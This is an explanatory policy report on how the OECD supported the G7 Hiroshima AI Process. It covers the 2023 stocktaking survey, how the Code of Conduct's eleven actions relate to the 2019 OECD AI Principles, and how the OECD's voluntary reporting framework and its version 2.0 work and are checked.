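# The OECD's role in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its reporting framework

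## What did the OECD bring to the G7's work on AI in 2023?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them high-income democracies. Its staff analyse policy, and its members agree on standards that they try to follow. The Group of Seven (G7) is smaller and less formal. The leaders and ministers of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States meet with the European Union through the year, under a rotating presidency. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on how to govern the most advanced AI systems.

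In 2023, OECD staff wrote the stocktaking report that opened the Hiroshima AI Process talks. They later built the reporting framework, a questionnaire and website through which organisations publish how they apply the G7's voluntary Code of Conduct. The framework has run on the OECD's website since 7 February 2025, and version 2.0 replaced the original on 28 May 2026, according to *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

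### The 2019 Principles

The OECD brought to the process a text that all seven G7 countries had already accepted. On 22 May 2019 the OECD Council, its governing body, adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A country that signs up to a Council Recommendation, which the OECD calls an "adherent", makes a political commitment that is not legally binding, and the OECD cannot penalise it for falling short.

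The OECD (2024) recounted in a report to its Council that an expert group known as AIGO did the preparatory work. It had more than 50 members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. The OECD's digital policy committee then approved a draft in March 2019.

Under five of the ten principles, the organisations and people who develop or operate AI should pursue inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect human-centred values and fairness; make their systems transparent and explainable; keep them robust, secure and safe; and be accountable for how those systems work. The other five recommend that governments invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape an enabling policy environment, build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally. In the recommendation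 on international co-operation, governments had already promised to work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", and the G7 later did roughly that.

By December 2023 all 38 OECD members had adhered to the Principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The leaders of the G20, which also includes China and India, had endorsed principles drawn from them in June 2019. The OECD also counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. That is weak evidence that the Principles changed anything, since governments had plenty of other reasons to write AI strategies and the OECD gets its data by asking the governments themselves. The drafters of the EU's AI Act and of the Council of Europe's convention on AI both used the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, which is better evidence of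 the Principles' influence.

Adherents' main complaint was that such general principles were hard to turn into practical measures. They asked the OECD for more specific guidance, especially on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video).

The Council has changed the Recommendation twice since 2019. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the term covers systems that generate content. A wider revision followed in May 2024. In its proposals for that revision the OECD wanted the text to deal with:

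- misinformation, disinformation and the integrity of information;
- misuse, whether deliberate or not, and uses outside a system's intended purpose;
- the information that AI actors should disclose about their systems;
- ways to address harm or undesired behaviour at any point in a system's life;
- responsible business conduct, including co-operation with suppliers and users.

The OECD also proposed expanding the passages on traceability and risk management and moving them under accountability. All these changes came too late for the G7's 2023 texts, so the negotiators had the 2019 principles to work from.

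### What the leaders asked for in May 2023

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024). Governments felt they had to respond. In the week of the Hiroshima summit, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told US lawmakers that regulating AI was essential, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

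The G7's digital ministers met on 29 and 30 April and planned further talks on generative AI. On 20 May the G7 leaders said there was a need to "immediately take stock" of the technology's opportunities and challenges, and told ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions by the end of the year. They suggested discussing governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use.

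The leaders acknowledged that their approaches to trustworthy AI might differ, but held that technical standards should reflect shared democratic values, according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. They were not aiming for a single law across the G7. Some members were inclined to legislate and others were not, so the seven countries and the EU first had to find out how far they saw the same problems, and a survey was a sensible way to begin.

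The leaders named two partners for the work, the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France founded GPAI, which began work in June 2020 and brings governments together with outside experts. The two partners were closely linked, because GPAI takes its values from the OECD Recommendation and has its secretariat at the OECD, as 上河辺 (2023) explains in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, written for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC.

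The OECD brought permanent staff who could run a survey and write it up. The G7 has no such staff of its own. According to the OECD's web page *Generative AI Issues*, its staff began working on generative AI in 2022 and held two workshops in April 2023. The OECD (2023) recorded that on 31 May, soon after the summit, they convened an online roundtable on generative AI with a new group of outside experts, whose co-chairs included Francesca Rossi of IBM and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

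### The questionnaire

The OECD published its stocktaking report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), on 7 September 2023, less than four months after the summit. One part briefly describes the growth of generative AI, using the OECD's own data, and the other analyses G7 members' answers to a questionnaire.

Japan held the G7 presidency that year, and its officials ran the exercise. Japan's communications ministry and two other Japanese government bodies set up the G7 working group on 30 May. The group met the next day and again on 5 July. Between those meetings, Japan sent the questionnaire to the G7 members and asked the OECD to analyse the replies, 上河辺 writes. It is less clear who wrote the questions. The OECD mentions a questionnaire "developed to support the stocktaking" in its abstract but doesn't name its author.

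A later survey gives a good idea of the G7 questionnaire's format. In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the national delegates in its AI working group, taking the questions on opportunities and risks from the G7 version. Respondents had to choose from a list the five greatest opportunities and five greatest risks of generative AI for their country or region. If the G7 members answered in the same way, a unanimous result means that every member put an item among its five, but not necessarily first.

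The OECD later reported that all G7 members chose productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global challenges as opportunities from AI. They also stressed health care, the climate crisis and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

Every respondent named disinformation and the related manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. That autumn, Canada's Privacy Commissioner gave a parliamentary committee the same ranking, with disinformation first, then copyright, then privacy, and said bias and discrimination were also among the top risks (openparliament.ca).

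The survey largely confirmed an agenda that the governments answering it had already set. The leaders had listed disinformation and intellectual property as topics in May, before Japan sent out the questions, and the ministers later described the report as a stocktaking "based on priorities highlighted" in the leaders' communiqué. Of the top three risks, only privacy was not on the leaders' list. The G7's data protection authorities had pressed that issue in the meantime, in a joint statement on generative AI on 21 June.

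The wider group of OECD adherents also put productivity first among the opportunities, with health care and innovation close behind. Their answers on risks differed from the G7's. Most chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and most also chose bias and risks to safety. They ranked the governance of advanced AI as both the most important and the most urgent policy priority. But of the 46 adherents, only 17 answered on opportunities and only seven on risks, so "most adherents" can mean as few as four countries, and the contrast with the G7's ranking is suggestive at best.

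The G7 survey was also small. The OECD has described it as covering the G7 countries and the EU, which allows for at most eight replies, so one changed answer would shift a result noticeably. All the respondents were public authorities, and the ministers said in September that they still planned to seek the views of companies, researchers and civil society groups. The OECD called the results "a snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023.

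### The figures on growth

The same caution applies to the data on generative AI. Venture capital investors put an estimated $12 billion into generative AI start-ups in the first half of 2023, Audrey Plonk of the OECD said in an interview for Capgemini Research Institute's *Gener(AI)ting the future* (2024).

Later full-year figures from the OECD show that the total rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $17.8 billion in 2023, or from 1% to 18.2% of all venture capital for AI. Venture investment in AI as a whole more than halved over the two years to 2023. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI accounts for much of the increase. Without it, the 2023 total would have been about $7.8 billion, still six times the 2022 figure.

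The OECD also tracked news reports of incidents and hazards involving generative AI, and found a steep rise from 2022. These counts measure press coverage, so they rise when journalists take more interest in a subject as well as when more goes wrong. The OECD has since changed how it groups articles into incidents, and warns that newer counts may not match earlier ones.

### What the ministers took from it

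The G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September 2023, the day the report came out. Japan's Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023) gives the meeting's length as one hour. That is too short for seven countries and the EU to negotiate a six-page statement, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand.

In their September 2023 statement, the G7 ministers endorsed four things to present to their leaders, listing the OECD's report first. The others were work towards guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems, and joint projects. The ministers described the report as "compiled and drafted by the OECD in July/August 2023" and said that the OECD Secretariat, its permanent staff, had worked from the G7 working group's input.

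The G7 adopted the OECD report's findings as a common list of concerns: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and data protection, fairness, and security and safety. It also listed opportunities in productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, health care, and tackling the climate crisis. At least one idea for a G7 project, research into ways of detecting AI-generated disinformation, also came from the report.

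The link between the report and the rules is looser. The ministers set out ten possible principles for developers:

- take safety measures before release;
- look for vulnerabilities after release;
- report publicly on what models can and cannot do;
- share information with governments, researchers and civil society;
- disclose plans for managing risk;
- invest in security, including against insiders;
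- help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
- put research on risks first;
- direct AI at the world's greatest challenges;
- advance international technical standards.

Some of these items directly address risks named in the survey. Watermarking is meant to counter disinformation, which every member had named. Most members had also named intellectual property, but it got no item of its own, and the ministers promised only to "continue to consider" copyright and data protection. The demand for protection against insiders is much more specific than any concern the ministers had taken from the report.

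The ministers credited the OECD Secretariat with the report but named no drafter for the list of ten items, so their statement does not show whether OECD staff helped draft it. They adopted the text in their own name, as commitments by their governments, and left each country free to apply the eventual principles through law, voluntary commitments or both.

The G7 leaders kept to this division of labour in their statement of 30 October 2023, which told their ministers to finish a comprehensive policy framework by the end of the year "in cooperation with" GPAI and the OECD.

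## What do the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct ask, and what do they take from the 2019 Principles?

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued the two texts that their ministers had planned in September. The shorter, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, lists 11 principles with a few lines of explanation under each. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns the same 11 headings into actions and adds much more guidance. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to applying the Code, but neither text is legally binding.

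Both texts apply to "advanced AI systems". The G7 does not define this term beyond giving two examples, the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. It sets no threshold of size, computing power or ability, so each company has to decide whether its systems count. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) suggests that the G7 left the term loosely defined to allow for later advances.

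Ten of the 11 principles follow the ministers' September list almost item for item. The eleventh covers training data, personal data and intellectual property, topics the ministers had put off.

### The December framework and the twelfth principle

The ministers met online on 1 December 2023, with the OECD and GPAI taking part, and adopted the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the framework's four elements: the OECD's stocktaking report, the Guiding Principles, the Code and joint projects. The ministers had endorsed the same four in September.

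Most of this already existed. The new parts were the principles for all AI actors and the joint projects, including a "Global Challenge" in which the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and others would test ideas for countering disinformation. The G7 (2023) ministers credited the OECD's report with an important role "as input to discussions" on the principles and the Code.

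The October principles were already supposed to apply to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeats the 11 headings and accepts that only developers can carry out some of them. For example, a hospital that licenses a chatbot can't secure a model it has no copy of, but it can watch for misuse and report faults.

The twelfth principle is to "promote and contribute to trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI systems". AI actors should look for ways to improve their own digital literacy, training and awareness, and other people's where appropriate. That includes understanding how advanced AI can worsen risks such as the spread of disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

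Both requests are mild, and developers had already received them in October. They now also apply to companies and people who only use AI. The ministers added that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt. The ministers left the Code at 11 actions, addressed to developers.

### Testing before and after release

Action 1 is the longest. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using their own testers and independent outside ones. The methods include red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several points, above all before release, and developers should document what they do. The Code also has a list of risks for them to consider "as appropriate", which does not appear in the Guiding Principles:

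- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or obtain, including for groups other than states;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models;
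- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

Under Action 2, developers should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and fix what they find. The G7 encourages them to let outsiders report problems, for instance by paying bounties to people who disclose weaknesses responsibly.

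### Reporting, sharing and internal rules

Action 3 affects the public most directly. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include details of safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's abilities and main limitations, its effects on matters such as bias and privacy, and red-teaming results. It should be clear enough for users and deployers (organisations that use AI in their own services) to understand it and use the system properly.

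Under Action 4, developers should share information with one another and with governments, civil society and researchers. This includes evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also work towards reporting incidents, but the Code sets no deadline or standard format for reports and designates no single body to receive them.

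Under Action 5, a company should adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management, keep them up to date and train staff in their duties. Its privacy policies should cover personal data, user prompts and the AI system's outputs.

### Security and the origin of content

Under Action 6, developers should protect their systems against outside attackers and insider threats from their own staff. The Code specifically mentions model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers should therefore store and handle weights in secure environments with limited access, and have a programme for detecting insider threats that is as strong as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets.

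Action 7 is about ways to show where content came from (its provenance). Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks or other techniques to mark what their systems generate. The data attached to the content should identify the model or service, but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to provide tools for checking whether an item came from their system. The G7 also encourages labels that tell people when they are dealing with AI.

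### Research, global challenges, standards and data

The next three actions are broader. Developers should give priority to research and investment that reduce risks, including risks to children, privacy and the environment (Action 8). They should direct advanced AI at problems such as the climate crisis, health and education, and support digital literacy (Action 9). They should help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate (Action 10).

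In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells doubts that some of these headings are regulatory principles at all. He calls the one on global challenges (Action 9) a political aspiration, and asks how the makers of AI for social media could ever show that they had met it. In his view, most of the substance is in five themes: risk management, transparency, sharing information on incidents, security and provenance. That seems about right, since a company could satisfy Action 9 by pointing to almost any charitable project.

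Action 11 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to limit harmful bias, and to adopt safeguards for privacy and copyright. Possible measures include training techniques that preserve privacy and tests that check whether a system reveals confidential data. The Code is weaker on transparency than the principle it is supposed to develop. Under the Guiding Principles, "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported", but the Code only lists transparency among the measures that developers "could" take. Sanchez-Graells objects that much of Action 11 is already law. He would have started with the duty to comply with that law, which the G7 mentions in the last line.

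### Side by side with the 2019 text

The G7 describes the Code as a living document, meant to "build on the existing OECD AI Principles" and account for newer advances in AI. The Guiding Principles contain nearly the same sentence. Three of the five values in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) have close counterparts in the Code.

| Subject | 2019 Principles | Code of Conduct |
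| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | AI actors should "provide meaningful information, appropriate to the context" | Action 3: publish a report for each significant release, with evaluations, limitations and red-teaming results |
| Robustness and security | Systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" | Actions 1 and 6: test at several points, partly with independent testers; restrict access to model weights; watch for insider threats |
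| Accountability | AI actors should be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" | Action 5: adopt, disclose and update risk management policies; train staff to follow them |

The Code's provisions on robustness clearly draw on the OECD's 2019 Principles. The OECD called on AI actors to ensure traceability in relation to "datasets, processes and decisions", and the G7 repeated the phrase in Action 1 of the Code. The OECD also called for systematic risk management at every phase of a system's life. The Code adds details on who should test systems, when, and for which dangers.

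The G7 changed the purpose of the transparency provisions as well as their detail. The 2019 text is largely about people affected by AI, who should know when they are dealing with it, understand its results and have enough information to challenge a decision that goes against them. The Code's transparency reports describe a model to those who use it or build on it, so someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system would find more help in the 2019 text. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to add specific ways for people to seek redress for harm from AI.

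The 2019 Principles cover accountability in a single sentence, and the Code's provisions on policies and training add some detail. But a company that discloses a weak policy and follows it has done most of what Action 5 requires. Neither text names a body that the company must answer to.

Other parts of the Code have little or no precedent in the 2019 Principles. The Principles asked AI actors to tell people when they were interacting with AI, but not to mark AI-generated content. They mentioned digital security but not model weights. Their examples of risk were privacy, digital security, safety and bias, whereas the Code's include biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

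Much of the new material resembles the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes those commitments as covering red teaming, cybersecurity and watermarking. They also included transparency reports, and part of the wording matches, with both texts calling for disclosure of "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, welcomed the Code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to extend the White House commitments beyond the United States. The G7 seems to have taken its values and general approach from the OECD, and many of its specific demands on developers from the White House commitments.

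The Guiding Principles and the Code leave out parts of the 2019 Principles. One aim of the 2019 Principles is to reduce gender inequality. Cupać (2025) points out in *The Gender Code* that neither Hiroshima text mentions gender, though she thinks their general language on rights and risks could cover it. Both texts also omit the OECD's references to labour rights and to the "capacity for human determination". The G7 countries still adhere to the 2019 Principles, so they haven't renounced any of this, but a company that works only from the Code will not come across it.

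### Is the Code too vague to matter?

Critics complain that the Code is too vague to follow and that it is voluntary. In early 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the 11 items "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement without further specification" in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*. The judgement carries some weight because it comes from supporters of the process, in a report that the Japanese government paid for. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who also want the Code to succeed, agree that its lack of specificity limits its practical use.

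Bommasani and colleagues compared six government policies with 100 indicators of transparency that they had developed for rating AI companies. The Code matched 12, of which seven concerned the model itself and five its use. None concerned the data, labour or computing power that went into building the model. The EU's AI Act matched 30, while the two other voluntary texts, Canada's code and the White House commitments, matched nine and seven. The 100 indicators are a demanding standard, since the researchers were promoting their own, much more detailed template for company reports, but the Code's lack of matches on training data is still a real gap.

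A more basic weakness is that the Code sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Under the Code, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and developers should match their efforts to the danger. Sanchez-Graells notes that the G7 offers no method for assessing risks or sorting them into tiers. Two companies could run the same test of whether a system helps with biological weapons, get the same worrying result and make opposite decisions about release, and both could say they had followed Action 1.

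The Code was also slow to gain formal commitments. Fifteen companies had signed the White House commitments by September 2023, and 22 organisations had endorsed Canada's code by February 2024. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that month that companies had not signed up to the G7's Code in the same way, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) repeats the point. Some companies, such as Inflection, had published statements of support.

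The G7 also wrote in the Code that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". Sanchez-Graells finds it striking that the EU and the UK could both support the text, when the EU was completing a detailed law and the UK wanted to avoid one, and concludes that it leaves them a great deal of freedom. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recounts that in Italy in 2024 the G7 leaders again accepted that their policies might differ, while promising to make their approaches more compatible. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sees this freedom as normal for international agreements on AI, in which companies and civil society take part but states decide what to negotiate and how to carry out what they agree.

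According to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that people with different perspectives could agree on it. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, called the amount of detail they did include a great achievement. Both the government and Matsuo have an interest in defending the text, but their argument is plausible, because the EU and the UK would hardly have agreed on binding rules within six months. The G7 also presented the Code as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

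Voluntary texts can still have practical effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that companies may adopt them in anticipation of regulation, businesses may cite them in contracts, and courts may consider them when deciding who is liable for harm. In 2024, Japan wrote the Guiding Principles into its AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. Unnamed members of the European Parliament told CSIS that the Code had directly inspired some sections of the AI Act. Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, only weeks after the Code came out, so any influence must have come late in the drafting.

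春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the G7's digital ministers again took the Hiroshima Process as their basis at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. They discussed "appropriate measures" that developers could take at every stage, before and after release, which is close to the language of Action 1. The chair's statement covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of control over AI, and it still relies on voluntary cooperation with developers.

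The G7 also promised in the Code to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms", in consultation with the OECD and others, to help organisations stay accountable. The ministers repeated the promise in December 2023, and under Italy's presidency in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to devise a monitoring system, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By then the G7 had specified that the monitoring would apply to organisations that chose to commit to the Code. It could therefore show what those organisations did about each action, but it did not cover the others, and the G7 had not set a level of safety against which to judge the answers.

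## How does the reporting framework work, and what does the OECD check?

In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, the G7's digital ministers committed to developing ways to monitor how organisations applied the Code. Their working group gave the job to the OECD. At the Apulia summit in June, the G7 leaders also said they would "develop a brand" to support the Code.

OECD staff drafted a questionnaire with advice from a task force of 17 organisations, which the OECD names on its website. Fourteen are companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, including OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI. The other three are a German AI research centre, France's national metrology laboratory and the non-profit SaferAI. Companies therefore had a large say in the questions they would later answer, which probably made the questions more practical but may also have made them less probing.

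Twenty organisations from 10 countries then piloted the draft, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They ranged from global technology companies to start-ups, universities and specialist AI auditing firms. The UK government dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024, but the G7 ministers put the start at 19 July. After the pilot, the OECD planned to compare the draft with other reporting frameworks and cut duplicate questions. The G7 finished the text in December, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April.

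### The questionnaire

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions under seven themes. The OECD lists the Code actions that each theme covers. Version 2.0 keeps the themes and their links to the Code but has fewer numbered questions.

| Theme | Code actions | Questions, version 1 | Questions, version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
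| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |

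All 11 actions appear somewhere, but the weighting in version 1 is a little odd. Action 9, on global challenges, is loosely worded but got four questions, while content provenance got two.

Almost all the questions in version 1 were open-ended, and the OECD marked only one as a yes/no question. Some covered several subjects. Question 1e, for example, was about the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk, who can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards those reports. A company could write only about metrics and still have completed the field.

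In places, the OECD also asked for less than the Code recommends. The Code sets a demanding standard for programmes that detect insider threats, but the OECD asked only whether the organisation had such a programme. The Code also refers to "unreasonable risks" without defining them, and in its first question the OECD invited each organisation to give its own definition.

### Following Action 7 into the form

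Action 7, on content provenance, is a useful example of how the OECD turned guidance into questions, because the Code is fairly specific there about how developers should mark AI-generated content and help people check for it.

In question 5a of version 1, the OECD asked what mechanisms, "if any", let users know that they were dealing with the organisation's AI. In 5b it asked whether and how the organisation used watermarks, labels or detection tools to help users identify AI-generated content, and whether it followed international standards. A separate question under the research theme covered work on better provenance methods.

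A company could answer "no" to 5b and still submit a complete report. If it answered "yes", it had to explain how, but the OECD did not specifically ask for some facts that a reader would want:

- which products and types of content carry a mark, since a company might mark images but not text;
- whether the mark identifies the model or service, as the Code recommends;
- whether the public can use the detection tool;
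- how often the mark survives editing or deliberate removal.

In version 2.0 these became questions 26 and 27. They have tick boxes for hidden marks, visible labels, detection tools and industry standards such as C2PA, a format for attaching signed information about a file's origin. Respondents "may also indicate" whether they have tested their marks against tampering. Readers can now count the organisations that use hidden marks, but will learn how well the marks work only if an organisation volunteers that information.

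### Who can file

Under the OECD's rules for version 1, an organisation can report only if it is based in a jurisdiction that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. The Recommendation therefore has a new use, because a government that adheres to it also makes its companies eligible to report.

The rules exclude organisations from some countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. Japan and its partners have brought these supporters together in the HAIP Friends Group, which had 57 member countries when Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the first round for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Their review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), found that organisations from 13 of those countries could not take part: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria,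 Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The figure dates from January 2026 and is uncertain for Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. All three belong to the EU, which adheres to the Recommendation as an institution, but Bogen and colleagues could not tell whether the EU's adherence was enough. They recommended opening the framework to the whole Friends Group. This seems sensible, since the Secretariat doesn't assess the substance of reports, so a report from a newly eligible country would need no more checking than any other.

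### From submission to publication

An eligible organisation fills in an online form. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can gather the information. That may be realistic for a small firm, but a large company is likely to take much longer because it has to get answers from its security, privacy and legal teams and then agree on what to publish.

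The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission. It does not have to attach evidence for each statement, though it can link to supporting documents.

The OECD Secretariat then checks three things:

- that the organisation is based in an eligible place;
- that it has answered every question;
- that its links and other supporting materials are accessible.

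A report can pass the OECD's completeness check without a substantive answer to every question. Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations answered a number of questions with "not applicable" in the first round, and the OECD published their reports. This answer was often reasonable, since a company that trains no models has nothing to report about training data.

Under the rules, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a company writes that outside experts test every model before release, OECD staff check that the box has text in it and that any link works, but they don't contact the experts. The OECD may ask for further supporting information that it will not publish, but the rules do not specify what staff would do with it.

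The OECD publishes each report in full on its website under the organisation's name. Organisations that also commit to the Code appear on a public list called the HAIP Brand, with their names, logos and reports. Being listed does not mean that an organisation's practices are endorsed or that it is certified as complying with the Code, as the OECD notes beside the reports. A customer who sees only the logo could easily miss that notice.

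Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD's press releases have only "invited" organisations to update their reports each year. But an organisation must complete the framework at least every 12 months to stay on the list. The OECD may remove an organisation that stops reporting, turns out to be based in an ineligible place, or fails to answer a request for additional information in time.

Most importantly, the OECD may delist an organisation if "it is found" that the organisation acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly gave false information. The rules do not specify who would find this out, how an outsider could complain or who would decide. Since the Secretariat does not investigate, it would presumably have to rely on journalists, regulators, researchers or the company's own staff. Removal is optional, and the published rules set no other penalty.

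### What does "monitoring" mean?

In December 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications called the framework a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance". The OECD made a weaker claim in February 2025, when it announced that the new framework "monitors the application" of the Code. By May 2026, it said only that version 2.0 "contributes to monitoring".

OECD staff collect organisations' descriptions of their own practices, publish them and analyse them as a group. This analysis can show which practices are common among the organisations that report and how their answers change from year to year, but it cannot establish that any one organisation does what it has written.

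Participation is also "at the discretion of individual organizations", according to the *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) from the business lobby group Business at OECD. A developer with something to hide can therefore decline to take part.

Publication provides some check, because customers, competitors and former employees can compare a company's report with what they know. A false statement therefore carries a risk that it would not carry in a private letter to a ministry. This check works better for some claims than for others. Anyone can test whether a chatbot tells users that it is an AI, but hardly anyone outside a company can see the more serious matter of how it stores its model weights.

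Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations state which parts of a report had been independently audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. Readers would then know which claims had some outside support, without the OECD having to carry out inspections itself. The OECD did not include a question about this in version 2.0.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says the update was meant to simplify reporting, bring in more kinds of organisation and keep up with the growing use of AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence.

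Bogen and colleagues had recommended some of the same changes in January, including questions suited to each respondent's role and a mix of structured and open answers. The OECD was probably already working on them, since it had the 2.0 pilot running by March. Companies in the first round had told the OECD they weren't sure whether to write as developers or deployers, or whether to describe one system or the whole organisation.

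Respondents to the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* begin by choosing one or more roles. Model developers train AI models, application developers build products on them, and deployers put AI to use in their organizations. The OECD marks each question with the roles it recommends should answer. A deployer such as a hospital or a bank has 22 of the 31 questions to consider, and can leave the one on sources of training data to model developers.

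The new form has 31 questions, down from 39, but it is longer than that count suggests because it also has more than 40 lettered sub-questions. Many of these are quick to answer because respondents can tick boxes before they write anything. On secure testing, for instance, they can choose from 15 measures, such as disconnecting the test system from the internet.

Ticked boxes make it possible to count practices across organisations, which was hard with essays of very different lengths. But a company that hired outside testers once ticks the same box as one that hires them for every release. A ready-made list also shows respondents good answers they might not have thought of. The free text that follows is meant to provide the missing detail, and it probably deserves more weight than the ticks.

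Some of the options are questionable. For example, a company can tick "non-consumptive use" of data in training as one of the "safeguards" that promote lawful use of training data. That reads more like an argument AI companies make in copyright disputes than a protection for authors.

The new form is clearly better on release decisions. The OECD now asks how organisations set the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "unreasonable" unless reduced, who has the authority to deploy a system, and what evidence that person needs. These questions address a gap in the Code, which sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The OECD does not set one either, and organisations without formal thresholds may describe their decision process instead. Still, if two companies would make opposite decisions on the same test result, they can now show this in their answers.

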